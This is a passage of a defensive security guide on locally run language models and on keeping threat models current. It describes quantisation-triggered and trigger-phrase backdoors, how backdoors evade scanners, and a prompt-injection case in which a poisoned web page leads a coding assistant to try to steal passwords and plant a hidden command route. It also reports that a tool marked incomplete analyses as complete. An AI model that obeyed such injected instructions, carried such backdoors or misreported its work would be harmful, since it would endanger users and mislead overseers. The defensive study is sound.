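Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files, because they look for malware and unsafe file formats, and the template contained only ordinary template commands. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness. Defences against prompt injection did not help either, because they try to limit the effect of instructions in users' messages or retrieved documents. One of them reduced the attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate tasks.

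A simple fix is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, because many organisations customise their templates and would receive constant false alarms. That objection matters for a site like Hugging Face, but a company that uses a few models can review each template once and compare later copies with the approved version.

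### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone converts it to a quantised GGUF file. The attack works because quantisation rounds the weights, which discards information. If a program stores weights to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model and work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those limits, so quantising it restores the malicious behaviour.

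GGUF's most popular methods are harder to attack than simple rounding because they choose the scale for a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how others round. The researchers could not calculate exact limits, so they estimated them from the difference between each weight and its quantised value. These estimates were accurate enough.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in an attack aimed at a common 4-bit format.

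| Measure | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

The attacked model wrote safer code than the original until someone quantised it, so its test results could have attracted users. The volunteer who quantises and uploads such a model may be honest, and their signature would be genuine. Switching to another GGUF format may not help. When the researchers targeted nine formats at once, between 11 and 44 per cent of code completions were secure, depending on the format.

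The quantised model misbehaves on ordinary requests, so a company can detect the problem by testing the exact file it plans to run. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising also restored the original level of code security. The right amount varied between models. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 worked well for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model but began to harm Llama, for which 0.0001 was enough.

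A company that trains the model further should test it again afterwards. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning itself activates the hidden behaviour.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A model can also learn to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. An attacker may be able to teach it this without access to the developer's systems, because developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents this would take. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

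Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

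Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. 250 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to put a useful backdoor into a finished product.

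The figure also covers only one of the risks to people who download models, that an honest developer collected poisoned text by accident. Someone who uploads their own fine-tuned version of a public model controls all the added training data and can use as many poisoned examples as they like.

Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with only the markers that normally open a conversation. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing parts of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then checks whether any of these fragments dominates the model's attention mechanism or makes its output unusually predictable. It doesn't have to find the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the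 backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The poisoned models all had a fixed response to the trigger, and Microsoft says that varied responses, such as insecure code, are harder to detect. The method also relies on the model leaking the data used to poison it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose backdoor was triggered by users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

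Newer methods have different gaps. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. It missed both of the backdoors in which the attacker had trained the model to evade the test. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looked for poisoning tied to a whole task, such as writing dialogue, rather than to a trigger phrase. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with the original and searches for phrases that only the fine-tuned one keeps repeating. By default it raises an alarm when a phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of answers on a task, so it could miss an attack whose phrase appears less often.

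### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and pickle scanners | Known ways of running code | New ways; altered templates; trained behaviour |
| SafeTensors format | Code in the weights file | Trained behaviour; malicious files supplied alongside it |
| Hash published by the developer | Changes to the developer's file | Problems already in that file |
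| Signature | Changes since signing; a false claim about who signed | A dishonest or mistaken signer |
| Template comparison | Added instructions | Anything in the weights |
| Tests of the quantised model | Bad behaviour on ordinary requests | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |
| Backdoor scanner | Many triggers with a fixed response | Varied responses; attackers who train against the scanner |

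A developer's hash cannot verify a GGUF file that a volunteer made, because quantisation changes every block of weights. Fogel and colleagues add that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or build records. The company can avoid this problem by downloading the developer's own SafeTensors file, checking its hash and quantising it in-house. It then has to trust only the developer. A malicious developer could still use the quantisation attack, so the company should also test the quantised model.

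### When no provider stands behind the model

The provider of a hosted model can filter requests and answers, notice an account that keeps trying attacks, and replace a faulty model for all its customers. A company that downloads a model has to do these things itself. If the developer discovers a backdoor, nobody can force the company to delete its copy, and a machine without an internet connection may never receive the warning. The threat register should name someone to follow the developer's security notices.

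People often add that local models are easier to fool. *The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025), a post from the software company Quesma, is a common source for this claim. Migdal tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that can run on a good home computer. One set of prompts asked for a web server and disguised a backdoor as a playful extra feature. The model included the backdoor in 95 per cent of 100 attempts with the most effective prompt and 86 per cent of 800 attempts with other versions. Another prompt, which distracted the model with rapid questions before asking for dangerous code, worked 43.5 per cent of the time.

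These results are worrying, but they don't show that local models are worse than hosted ones at resisting instructions hidden in documents. The experiment put the malicious request in the prompt itself, so it measured whether the model would write dangerous code when asked. It covered only one local model, and Migdal made only a few spot checks on the hosted model GPT-5, which seemed to resist the backdoor prompt but sometimes complied with the other prompt.

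Several studies compare open and hosted models more directly. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) injected instructions into the source material that models used to write compliance documents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) included attacks on agents that handled legal work. *AutoPI* (2026) ran the standard attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used test for agents with tools. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also used AgentDojo and added attacks meant to produce a wrong result close to what the user requested.

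| Study | Success against open models | Success against hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 84–90% (three models with 7 or 8 billion weights) | GPT-4o 55.8%; Claude Sonnet 5 10.7% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | OSS-120B 30.9% | GPT-5.4 58.1%; Claude Opus 4.6 9.5% |
| *AutoPI* | Qwen3.6-35B 10.4% | Haiku 5.5 4.1% |
| *On Task, Off Track*, standard attacks | 0.7–2.2% (GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3) | 0.0–0.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 5) |
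| *On Task, Off Track*, wrong result close to the task | 6.2–16.4% (same models) | 3.4–13.7% (same models) |

The rates in different rows are not comparable because the attacks differ. Within each row, the most resistant model is a hosted one, but some open models do better than some hosted ones. OSS-120B's advantage over GPT-5.4 is partly accidental, because OSS-120B could handle less text and sometimes missed the malicious instruction. The small models in the first row are older than the open models in the other rows.

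Choosing a larger open model is not a dependable defence against prompt injection. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tried the same attacks on seven open models with 8 to 120 billion weights. Between 53 and 64 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and the largest models were no safer than the rest, though the test had no matched control. In a public competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

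Low success rates for standard attacks can also understate the risk. In *IterInject* (2026), the initial attack text succeeded in 5 of 248 cases against Qwen3.5-27B. The number rose to 162 when the attacker could revise the text after each failure. An attacker can download the same model the company uses and practise attacks on it privately, without an account that a provider could close.

In the Hacker News discussion of *The security paradox of local LLMs*, a user called simonw objected that it hardly matters which models are easier to trick, because a determined attacker can trick any of them. The choice of model does matter somewhat, since a more resistant one will fail less often and take more effort to attack, but a company still should not give an assistant dangerous permissions just because its model did well in a test.

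### Reasons to run the model locally anyway

8kSec gives practical reasons for using local models in security work. Contracts may forbid a consultant from sending a client's source code to another company. Analysts often study malware on isolated networks, where a hosted model is unavailable.

The company also decides when the model changes. It can test one version, record its hash and keep using it, whereas a hosted service may change the model without changing its name. 8kSec recommends choosing an exact version, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a new file. However, known weaknesses remain until someone replaces the model.

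Confidentiality also depends on what the assistant can do. If it can read the client's code and contact any website, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it send the code out, even though the model runs locally.

### A coding assistant reads a poisoned page

Whatever STRIDE category a team uses for prompt injection, the model should not make the final decision about its own actions. Microsoft recommends a deterministic mediator, an ordinary program outside the model that allows or refuses each action. "Deterministic" means that the same request under the same rules always gets the same decision. The mediator does not take the model's reasons into account, so persuasive wording cannot affect the decision.

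A developer at an online shop asks a local coding assistant to add a payment library and follow the instructions on the library's website. On one of the website's pages, an attacker has added instructions for coding assistants to read the developer's password file, send it to a "diagnostics" address, install a helper package and add a hidden way to run commands on the shop's server. The model treats these instructions as part of the task.

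The assistant has no direct access to files or the internet. It sends each request to the mediator, which applies the company's rules.

| Request | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the library's website | Approved web addresses only | Allow |
| Read the password file | Files in the project folder only | Refuse |
| Send data to the "diagnostics" address | Approved web addresses only | Refuse |
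| Install the helper package | Packages on the company's list only | Refuse |
| Change the checkout code | Files in the project folder only | Allow |
| Run the shop's tests | Only in a sandbox without passwords or internet access | Allow |
| Publish the new version | A developer must approve that exact version | Wait |

The mediator has to check the whole web address, because the assistant could send stolen text to an approved website by putting it at the end of the address. It also has to check each file's real location, because a shortcut inside the project folder might lead to a file elsewhere. A general permission to run any command outside the sandbox would make the mediator's other rules pointless. The rules must also be stored where the assistant cannot edit them. Microsoft also limits how often an action may happen, and has the mediator hold the passwords and release them only for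 approved actions.

The mediator allowed the change to the checkout code because writing code is the assistant's job, so the new version may contain the hidden command feature. Migdal recommends scanning generated code for dangerous functions and running it first in a sandbox. A scan could find code that runs commands sent by a visitor, but it would probably miss a subtler change, such as a missing check on the price. Before approving publication, the developer should compare the changes with the original request and ask why a payment feature needs to run commands.

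The same rules limit the damage if the harmful request comes from an altered template or a backdoor in the weights, since the mediator applies them regardless of why the model made the request. They do not help with a malicious pickle file, because its code runs before the model makes any requests. The company should therefore load models under a separate account that has no stored passwords, no access to the project and no internet connection.

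## Keeping a threat model current

A threat model describes a system at one moment. Its assumptions can become false when the system changes, or someone can discover a flaw that shows they were already false. A threat register can help with both problems if each row lists an owner, a test of the assumption and the events that should prompt a review.

### One register through 2026

The following register is an illustration. In January 2026, an accountancy firm installs Ollama on a workstation so that one tax accountant can summarise clients' documents. The firm's administrator maintains the workstation.

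| Row | Threat | Assumption in January | Owner | Test | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | Spoofing: a stranger sends prompts as the accountant | Only programs on the workstation can reach Ollama | Administrator | A request from another computer fails | The listening address, firewall or router settings change |
| Senders | Repudiation: nobody can show who sent a prompt | Only one person uses the server | Tax manager | The workstation has one ordinary user account | Anyone else gets access |
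| Model file | Tampering: someone replaces the model | Only the administrator can write to its folder, and the original download was genuine | Administrator | The file's hash matches the recorded one before each start | The model changes, or another account can write to the folder |
| Loader | Information disclosure: a malformed model file makes Ollama reveal its memory | Ollama checks the file, and only trusted people can load one | Administrator | The installed version has no published loader flaw | Someone publishes a loader flaw, or more people can load a model |
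| Cache | Information disclosure: response times reveal another user's prompt | Everyone who uses the server may see all the prompts | Tax manager | Every user is also on the list of people allowed to see the clients' files | A new group gets access, or research shows a new way to use timing |
| Overload | Denial of service: long documents hold up the server | One person sends one document at a time | Administrator | A short prompt sent after the longest allowed document gets an answer within 30 seconds | The number of users or the model changes |
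| Hidden instructions | Elevation of privilege: text in a client's document controls what the model does | The model has no tools, and the accountant checks every answer | Tax manager | Ten documents with hidden instructions cause no action outside the chat window | The model, its tools or the checks on its answers change |

When a row reopens, its owner checks the assumption, reruns the test and changes the countermeasure if necessary. Five events reopen rows during the year. The loader flaw and the cache research are real, and the other events are invented.

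| Event | Rows that reopen |
|---|---|
| March: four more tax accountants get access over the office network | Callers, senders, loader, overload |
| May: MITRE publishes the record of Ollama's loader flaw | Loader |
| June: the personnel department gets access | Senders, cache, overload |
| September: the firm replaces the model | Model file, overload, hidden instructions |
| December: the tax manager learns of new research on cache timing | Cache |

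In March, the administrator puts a proxy in front of Ollama and gives each person a separate login. The proxy records who sends each request and limits the length of documents. The cache row stays closed because all five accountants work for the same clients and are allowed to see each other's prompts. The administrator accepts the risk that any of the five can now ask Ollama to load a model.

The May record describes CVE-2026-7482, the flaw that let a malformed model file copy Ollama's memory into a new model. The same day, the firm stops everyone except the administrator from loading models and installs the corrected version, which has been available for more than nine weeks. The loader row stayed closed throughout those weeks, although its assumption was false. The administrator therefore adds a condition that every new version of Ollama reopens the row, even if the release notes don't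 mention security.

The personnel department uses the server for salaries and dismissals, so from June some prompts must be hidden from some users. The firm sets the proxy to delay fast answers until a slow one would have been ready. It also adds a test in which two accounts send the same new text, and the second answer must not take less time than the first. The June review finds that the tax manager can read the proxy's log and see when personnel staff use the model. No row covers this threat, so the firm adds one for the log.

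In September, the new model fails the hash check, as it should. Before recording the new hash, the administrator checks where the file came from and compares its chat template with the developer's published version. The new model is also slower. A short prompt sent after a long document now waits 50 seconds, so the administrator lowers the limit on document length.

The December research, by Sun and Xiao, found that delaying fast answers does not hide a cache match, because requests waiting behind the matching one still finish early. The firm's test had passed every time since June, but it timed only the matching request, so the research undermines both the test and the countermeasure. Sun and Xiao ran their experiments on vLLM and SGLang, so the firm does not know whether its own server leaks this way, but it no longer has good evidence that it doesn't. The firm moves the personnel department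 to a separate computer, which makes the original assumption true again.

### Rescoring the loader flaw

The official CVSS score of 9.1 applies when an attacker anywhere on the internet can reach Ollama without a login. An organisation can adjust a CVSS score to its own installation. The accountancy firm rates the impact on confidentiality as high, on availability as low and on integrity as none, which gives an impact score of 4.22. The exploitability score depends on who can make Ollama load a model.

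| Who can load a model | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet, without a login | 3.89 | 8.2 |
| Anyone on the office network with a staff login | 2.07 | 6.3 |
| Only the administrator, on the office network | 0.90 | 5.2 |

When the record appears in May, the firm's score is 6.3. The administrator lowers it to 5.2 by setting the proxy to refuse such requests from everyone else, then removes the flaw by installing the update.

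The lower scores are valid only while the proxy and the office router work as the firm assumes, so the register lists their settings beside each score.

### Events inside and outside the firm

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) reports that OWASP recommends repeating threat modelling after security incidents and when a team adds features or changes the infrastructure. That advice covers the firm's changes in March, June and September, but it does not clearly cover the loader flaw or the cache research, because in those cases the firm had changed nothing and suffered no incident.

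Outside events can affect a system that has not changed for years. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Whitepapers and Advisories* warns that attacks on GPS have become more common and more widespread, and that the equipment for them has become cheaper. It advises every organisation that relies on GPS for location or time to update its threat models. The solar-powered audio sensor described earlier relies on GPS, because its server withholds the disk key if the sensor seems to have left its permitted area. Someone who can fake a GPS signal might lock out a legitimate sensor at its next restart, or make a stolen one appear to be inside that area.

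Each row's owner should know which sources to follow for this kind of news. A regular review can catch what the owners miss, but it is too slow to be the main trigger. If the firm had reviewed its register only every January, none of the year's five events would have reopened a row until 2027.

### Threat models stored with the code

A threat model in a separate document is easy to forget when someone changes the software. Many teams already keep their programs and settings in a version-control system, which records every change and who made it. They can keep the register there too, as a text file. In June, the firm's cache row might look like this:

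```
row: cache
assumption: delayed answers hide cache matches
owner: tax manager
test: tests/cache_timing.py
reopen if changed: users.yaml, proxy.conf
next review: 2026-12-31
```

If someone edits the list of users or the proxy's settings, an automatic check can run the test and block the change until the tax manager approves it. The check cannot detect a shared password or a new research paper, so the row still needs an owner and a review date.

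EdgeSentry is a software library that signs records on field devices and verifies them when they reach a cloud service. Its *STRIDE Threat Model* supports an application for level 3 of Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, a security rating for connected products. The document lists 19 threats and gives each a countermeasure, in most cases with the source file that contains it. The summary marks 15 as implemented in the library and leaves four, including encrypted connections, to whoever installs it.

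These links are useful in both directions, so a programmer about to edit the file that rejects unknown devices can see that it protects against both spoofing and elevation of privilege. The document names no owners, however, and its summary links threats to source files but not to tests. A tick therefore shows that someone wrote a countermeasure, which is weaker evidence than a passing test.

One of the ticks depends on a default setting in Axum, the web framework EdgeSentry uses, that rejects requests larger than 2 megabytes. A future version of Axum could change that limit without anyone editing EdgeSentry's code. A test that sends a 3-megabyte request and checks that it is rejected would reveal the change.

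The summary also ticks every denial-of-service threat, although the text says that the library does not yet limit how many requests each device can send. Requests from unknown addresses are blocked, but an approved device that someone has taken over could still flood the service.

The document has no date or revision history, so readers can't tell whether anyone has revised it. It gives the version of the flaw database it used only as "current". It mentions a security advisory numbered 2026, so at least part of it dates from that year or later. Recording the code version and the database date would let an assessor see how old the analysis was.

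### Component inventories and flaw databases

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the third-party software in a product, with version numbers. A program can compare the list with a database of published flaws every day and alert the team to any match.

EdgeSentry's document shows why exact versions matter. The product contains three versions of rustls-webpki, a library that checks security certificates. The advisory RUSTSEC-2026-0049 affected the library, and the developers updated one copy but left the other two because other components depend on them.

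They recorded a reason for each exception, which is good practice, but the reasons are not equally strong. For one copy, they argue that the flaw cannot be exploited because their code never checks lists of revoked certificates. That exception rests on an assumption and should be reopened if a programmer adds such a check. For the other copy, they say only that no corrected version exists in that series, which explains why they have not fixed the flaw but is no reason to think the product is safe.

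The accountancy firm's inventory for its language model server should list the software, including Ollama, the proxy and the graphics driver. It should also record the model file's hash, source and chat template, and who quantised it. A vulnerability database can list known flaws in the firm's version of Ollama, but it will probably contain nothing about a backdoor in a particular GGUF file, so the firm also has to follow the model developer's notices.

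### What changed in the OWASP list

Catalogues of attacks help a team find threats that were unknown when it drew the diagram. MITRE ATT&CK describes techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems, and MITRE ATLAS does the same for AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is shorter and ranks broad kinds of risk. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August. The table uses the summary in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Invicti, 2026), in which the security company Invicti compares the new edition with the 2025 one.

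| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and ones that persist in memory |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | None reported |
| 3 | Excessive agency: a model has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 | Refers to OWASP's separate list for agents |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Includes misplaced trust in downloaded files |
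| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Includes the corruption of fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Focuses on requests that are cheap to send but expensive to answer |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Includes wrong answers that trigger actions in other systems |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Covered only the system prompt before; now covers everything the model reads but the user cannot see |
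| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses, in the indexes that models use to search documents | 8 | None |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Adds terminals that obey control codes, and programs that automatically open links in the output |

For the first time, OWASP checked its experts' votes against 7,714 real incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

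Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which may leave out many injections because there is often no specific software to fix. By contrast, experts ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents.

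A change in scope can be a good reason to reopen a row, but a change in rank is not, since it gives no information about a particular server. A firm that prevents overload only by limiting the number of requests should reopen its row on overload, because a single prompt can keep a reasoning model busy for a long time. Invicti's summary also recommends limits based on tokens and spending.

The register should also record which edition each risk label comes from. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and means misinformation in the 2026 edition, so a row labelled only "LLM07" is ambiguous. The 2026 edition helps by mapping its ten risks to fixed versions of nine other frameworks, including ATLAS.

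### Legal duties to update

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to document a cybersecurity risk assessment and update it as appropriate during the product's support period, which is normally at least five years. They will also need an inventory of at least the components the product uses directly.

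The maker of the warehouse camera would have to meet these duties if it sold the camera in the EU, but the accountancy firm would not, because it only uses its server and does not sell it.

The act does not require STRIDE or list the events that should prompt an update. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems published around the turn of 2026, calls for threat modelling whenever someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. Under that rule, the firm would have had to review its server in March, when the administrator changed the listening address. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

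Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers that want to sell a connected medical device in the United States to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing flaws after release, and an inventory of the device's software. The FDA's guidance also recommends updating the security risk report when new threats or vulnerabilities are found, including after release. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it may have to convince the FDA that its own approach is as good.

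### STRIDE GPT and a report that missed two services

A threat model would be easier to keep current if software could redo the analysis after every change. STRIDE GPT is a free tool that uses a language model to draft threats, countermeasures and tests from a written description, a diagram or the program's code. It can label threats with techniques from the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues, taking the labels from stored copies so that the model cannot invent them.

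The release notes for version 0.20 describe a serious failure in earlier versions. The tool planned its analysis from an alphabetical sample of files, and one large folder could fill the sample. In a test on crAPI, an insecure practice application made by OWASP, the tool left two of the six services out of its plan but still marked the analysis as complete. When the analysis of a part crashed, earlier versions also recorded that part the same way as one with no threats.

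Version 0.20 samples every folder and records why the analysis of each part ended. It also requires the model to quote code as evidence for each threat and checks the quotation against the file. This makes it harder for the model to invent evidence, but it can't reveal threats the model missed. If the code changes before a user resumes an interrupted analysis, the tool won't combine the old findings with the new code.

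The tool needs its own threat model. Before version 0.20, its language model could read the hidden folders of a version-control system, where automated build systems sometimes store access tokens. A team should run such a tool in an environment that contains no passwords.

Batista tested an older version of STRIDE GPT on SUNDIAL, an application from a Portuguese engineering institute. Batista first built a threat model by hand, then tried three language models with four kinds of prompt. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5 for similarity to the handmade one. No combination of model and prompt came close to the handmade threat model in every STRIDE category. The best prompt in most categories asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave examples of generic threats to avoid.

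This is a useful result for one application, but the scoring treats the handmade threat model as the correct answer. If the tool had found a real threat that Batista overlooked, that finding could have lowered its score.

### How AegisShield passed its test

Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield on STRIDE GPT and added information about recent attacks and known flaws. The evaluation used 15 published case studies in which experts had identified 243 threats. AegisShield, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, analysed each case 30 times and listed 18 threats each time, or 8,100 in total. Another program then scored how close the generated threats were in meaning to the experts' threats, with 1 meaning identical.

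The average score was 0.51, and 1,594 of the 21,870 comparisons (7.3 per cent) reached Grofsky's threshold of 0.7. Yet Grofsky concludes that the tool succeeded in 14 of the 15 cases, because significantly more than half of the runs in each passed.

A run passed if at least one comparison reached the threshold. The totals imply that each run compared every expert threat with three generated ones, probably those in the same STRIDE category. The largest case had 32 expert threats, so each run on it made 96 comparisons and could pass while missing 31 of the 32 threats. The results do not include the number of expert threats, out of 243, that no run found, which would be more informative.

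AegisShield also linked 85.4 per cent of its threats to an ATT&CK technique. That figure seems to count every threat linked to a real technique, whether or not the technique was appropriate. The rate was lowest for repudiation threats, at 73.5 per cent.

The best evidence for AegisShield is its speed. It produced a full report in less than ten minutes, whereas manual analysis takes hours or days in other work that Grofsky cites. Grofsky did not time analysts on the same cases, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

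The tool's output was slightly easier to read than the experts' descriptions. The tool listed three threats in each category for every system, so no category was empty. But a simple system may not have three credible repudiation threats, and a complicated one may have far more than three ways to leak information.

### ASTRIDE's synthetic diagrams

Bandara and colleagues evaluated ASTRIDE, which adds a category for AI agents to STRIDE. They trained image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams, each labelled with its threats. Another language model combined these models' findings into one report.

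In the paper, the models' errors fell during training, but a gap between training and validation errors suggested that they had partly memorised the examples. After training, one model found false context and unsafe use of tools in a diagram where it had previously found only prompt injection.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification, but they do not report how many threats it missed or wrongly added. They could have measured both, because they had set aside a sixth of the diagrams for testing. However, the synthetic diagrams are probably tidier than those real teams draw, so a good score on them might not carry over to real diagrams.

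### Sorting six threats to 5G networks

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested the narrower skill of assigning STRIDE categories to threats. They gave eight language models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which categories applied to each. The models had 1 to 8 billion weights, and some had extra training in telecommunications or security. Different prompts and settings gave 52 configurations.

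With six threats and six categories, each configuration had to make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer was yes in 14 of them. The best configuration found 11 of the 14 and wrongly added seven. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which penalises both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrongly added + missed) = 22 ÷ (22 + 7 + 3) = 68.75 per cent

They then reduced the score for unusable answers, but this configuration gave none.

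Ticking all six categories for every threat would find all 14 correct labels and add 22 wrong ones, for an F1 score of 56 per cent. Only eight of the 52 configurations scored higher. Larger models generally did better, but extra training in security or telecommunications did not reliably help. Some answers were blank, while others named categories that do not exist or contradicted their own explanations. No answer indicated uncertainty.

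The experiment is too small and its models are too weak to show what the best models of late 2026 can do. The labels it treats as correct are also debatable, as STRIDE labels usually are. Above all, the researchers supplied the threats, so the experiment did not test whether the models could find and describe threats themselves, which is harder than labelling them.

### What nobody has tested

These tools are quick, go through every category and produce output in a consistent format, so they are a reasonable second check after a team has written its own list. They are also better than no analysis for an organisation that has nobody to do it, provided someone reads the results critically.

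The evaluations did not test the failures that would matter most, since none measured how often a tool misses a threat that later causes harm and none deliberately gave a tool a wrong diagram. STRIDE GPT can use a user-confirmed diagram as the authoritative description of the system. If the accountancy firm confirmed its January diagram and forgot to update it, the tool would have no basis in June for identifying what the personnel department could learn from the cache. Analysing the code directly would avoid relying on some outdated diagrams, but code does not show who has a login or how the office router is set up.

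The evaluations also did not test whether a tool can update an existing threat model. Running a tool before and after a change and comparing the two lists is of limited help, because almost every line would differ even if the system had not changed. AegisShield analysed each system 30 times, yet fewer than 1 per cent of the 8,100 threats it generated were duplicates.

A better test would give the tool an existing register and a description of one change, then check which rows it reopened. For the accountancy firm in June, the tool should reopen the rows for senders, cache and overload, leave the other four closed, and suggest a new row for the log.
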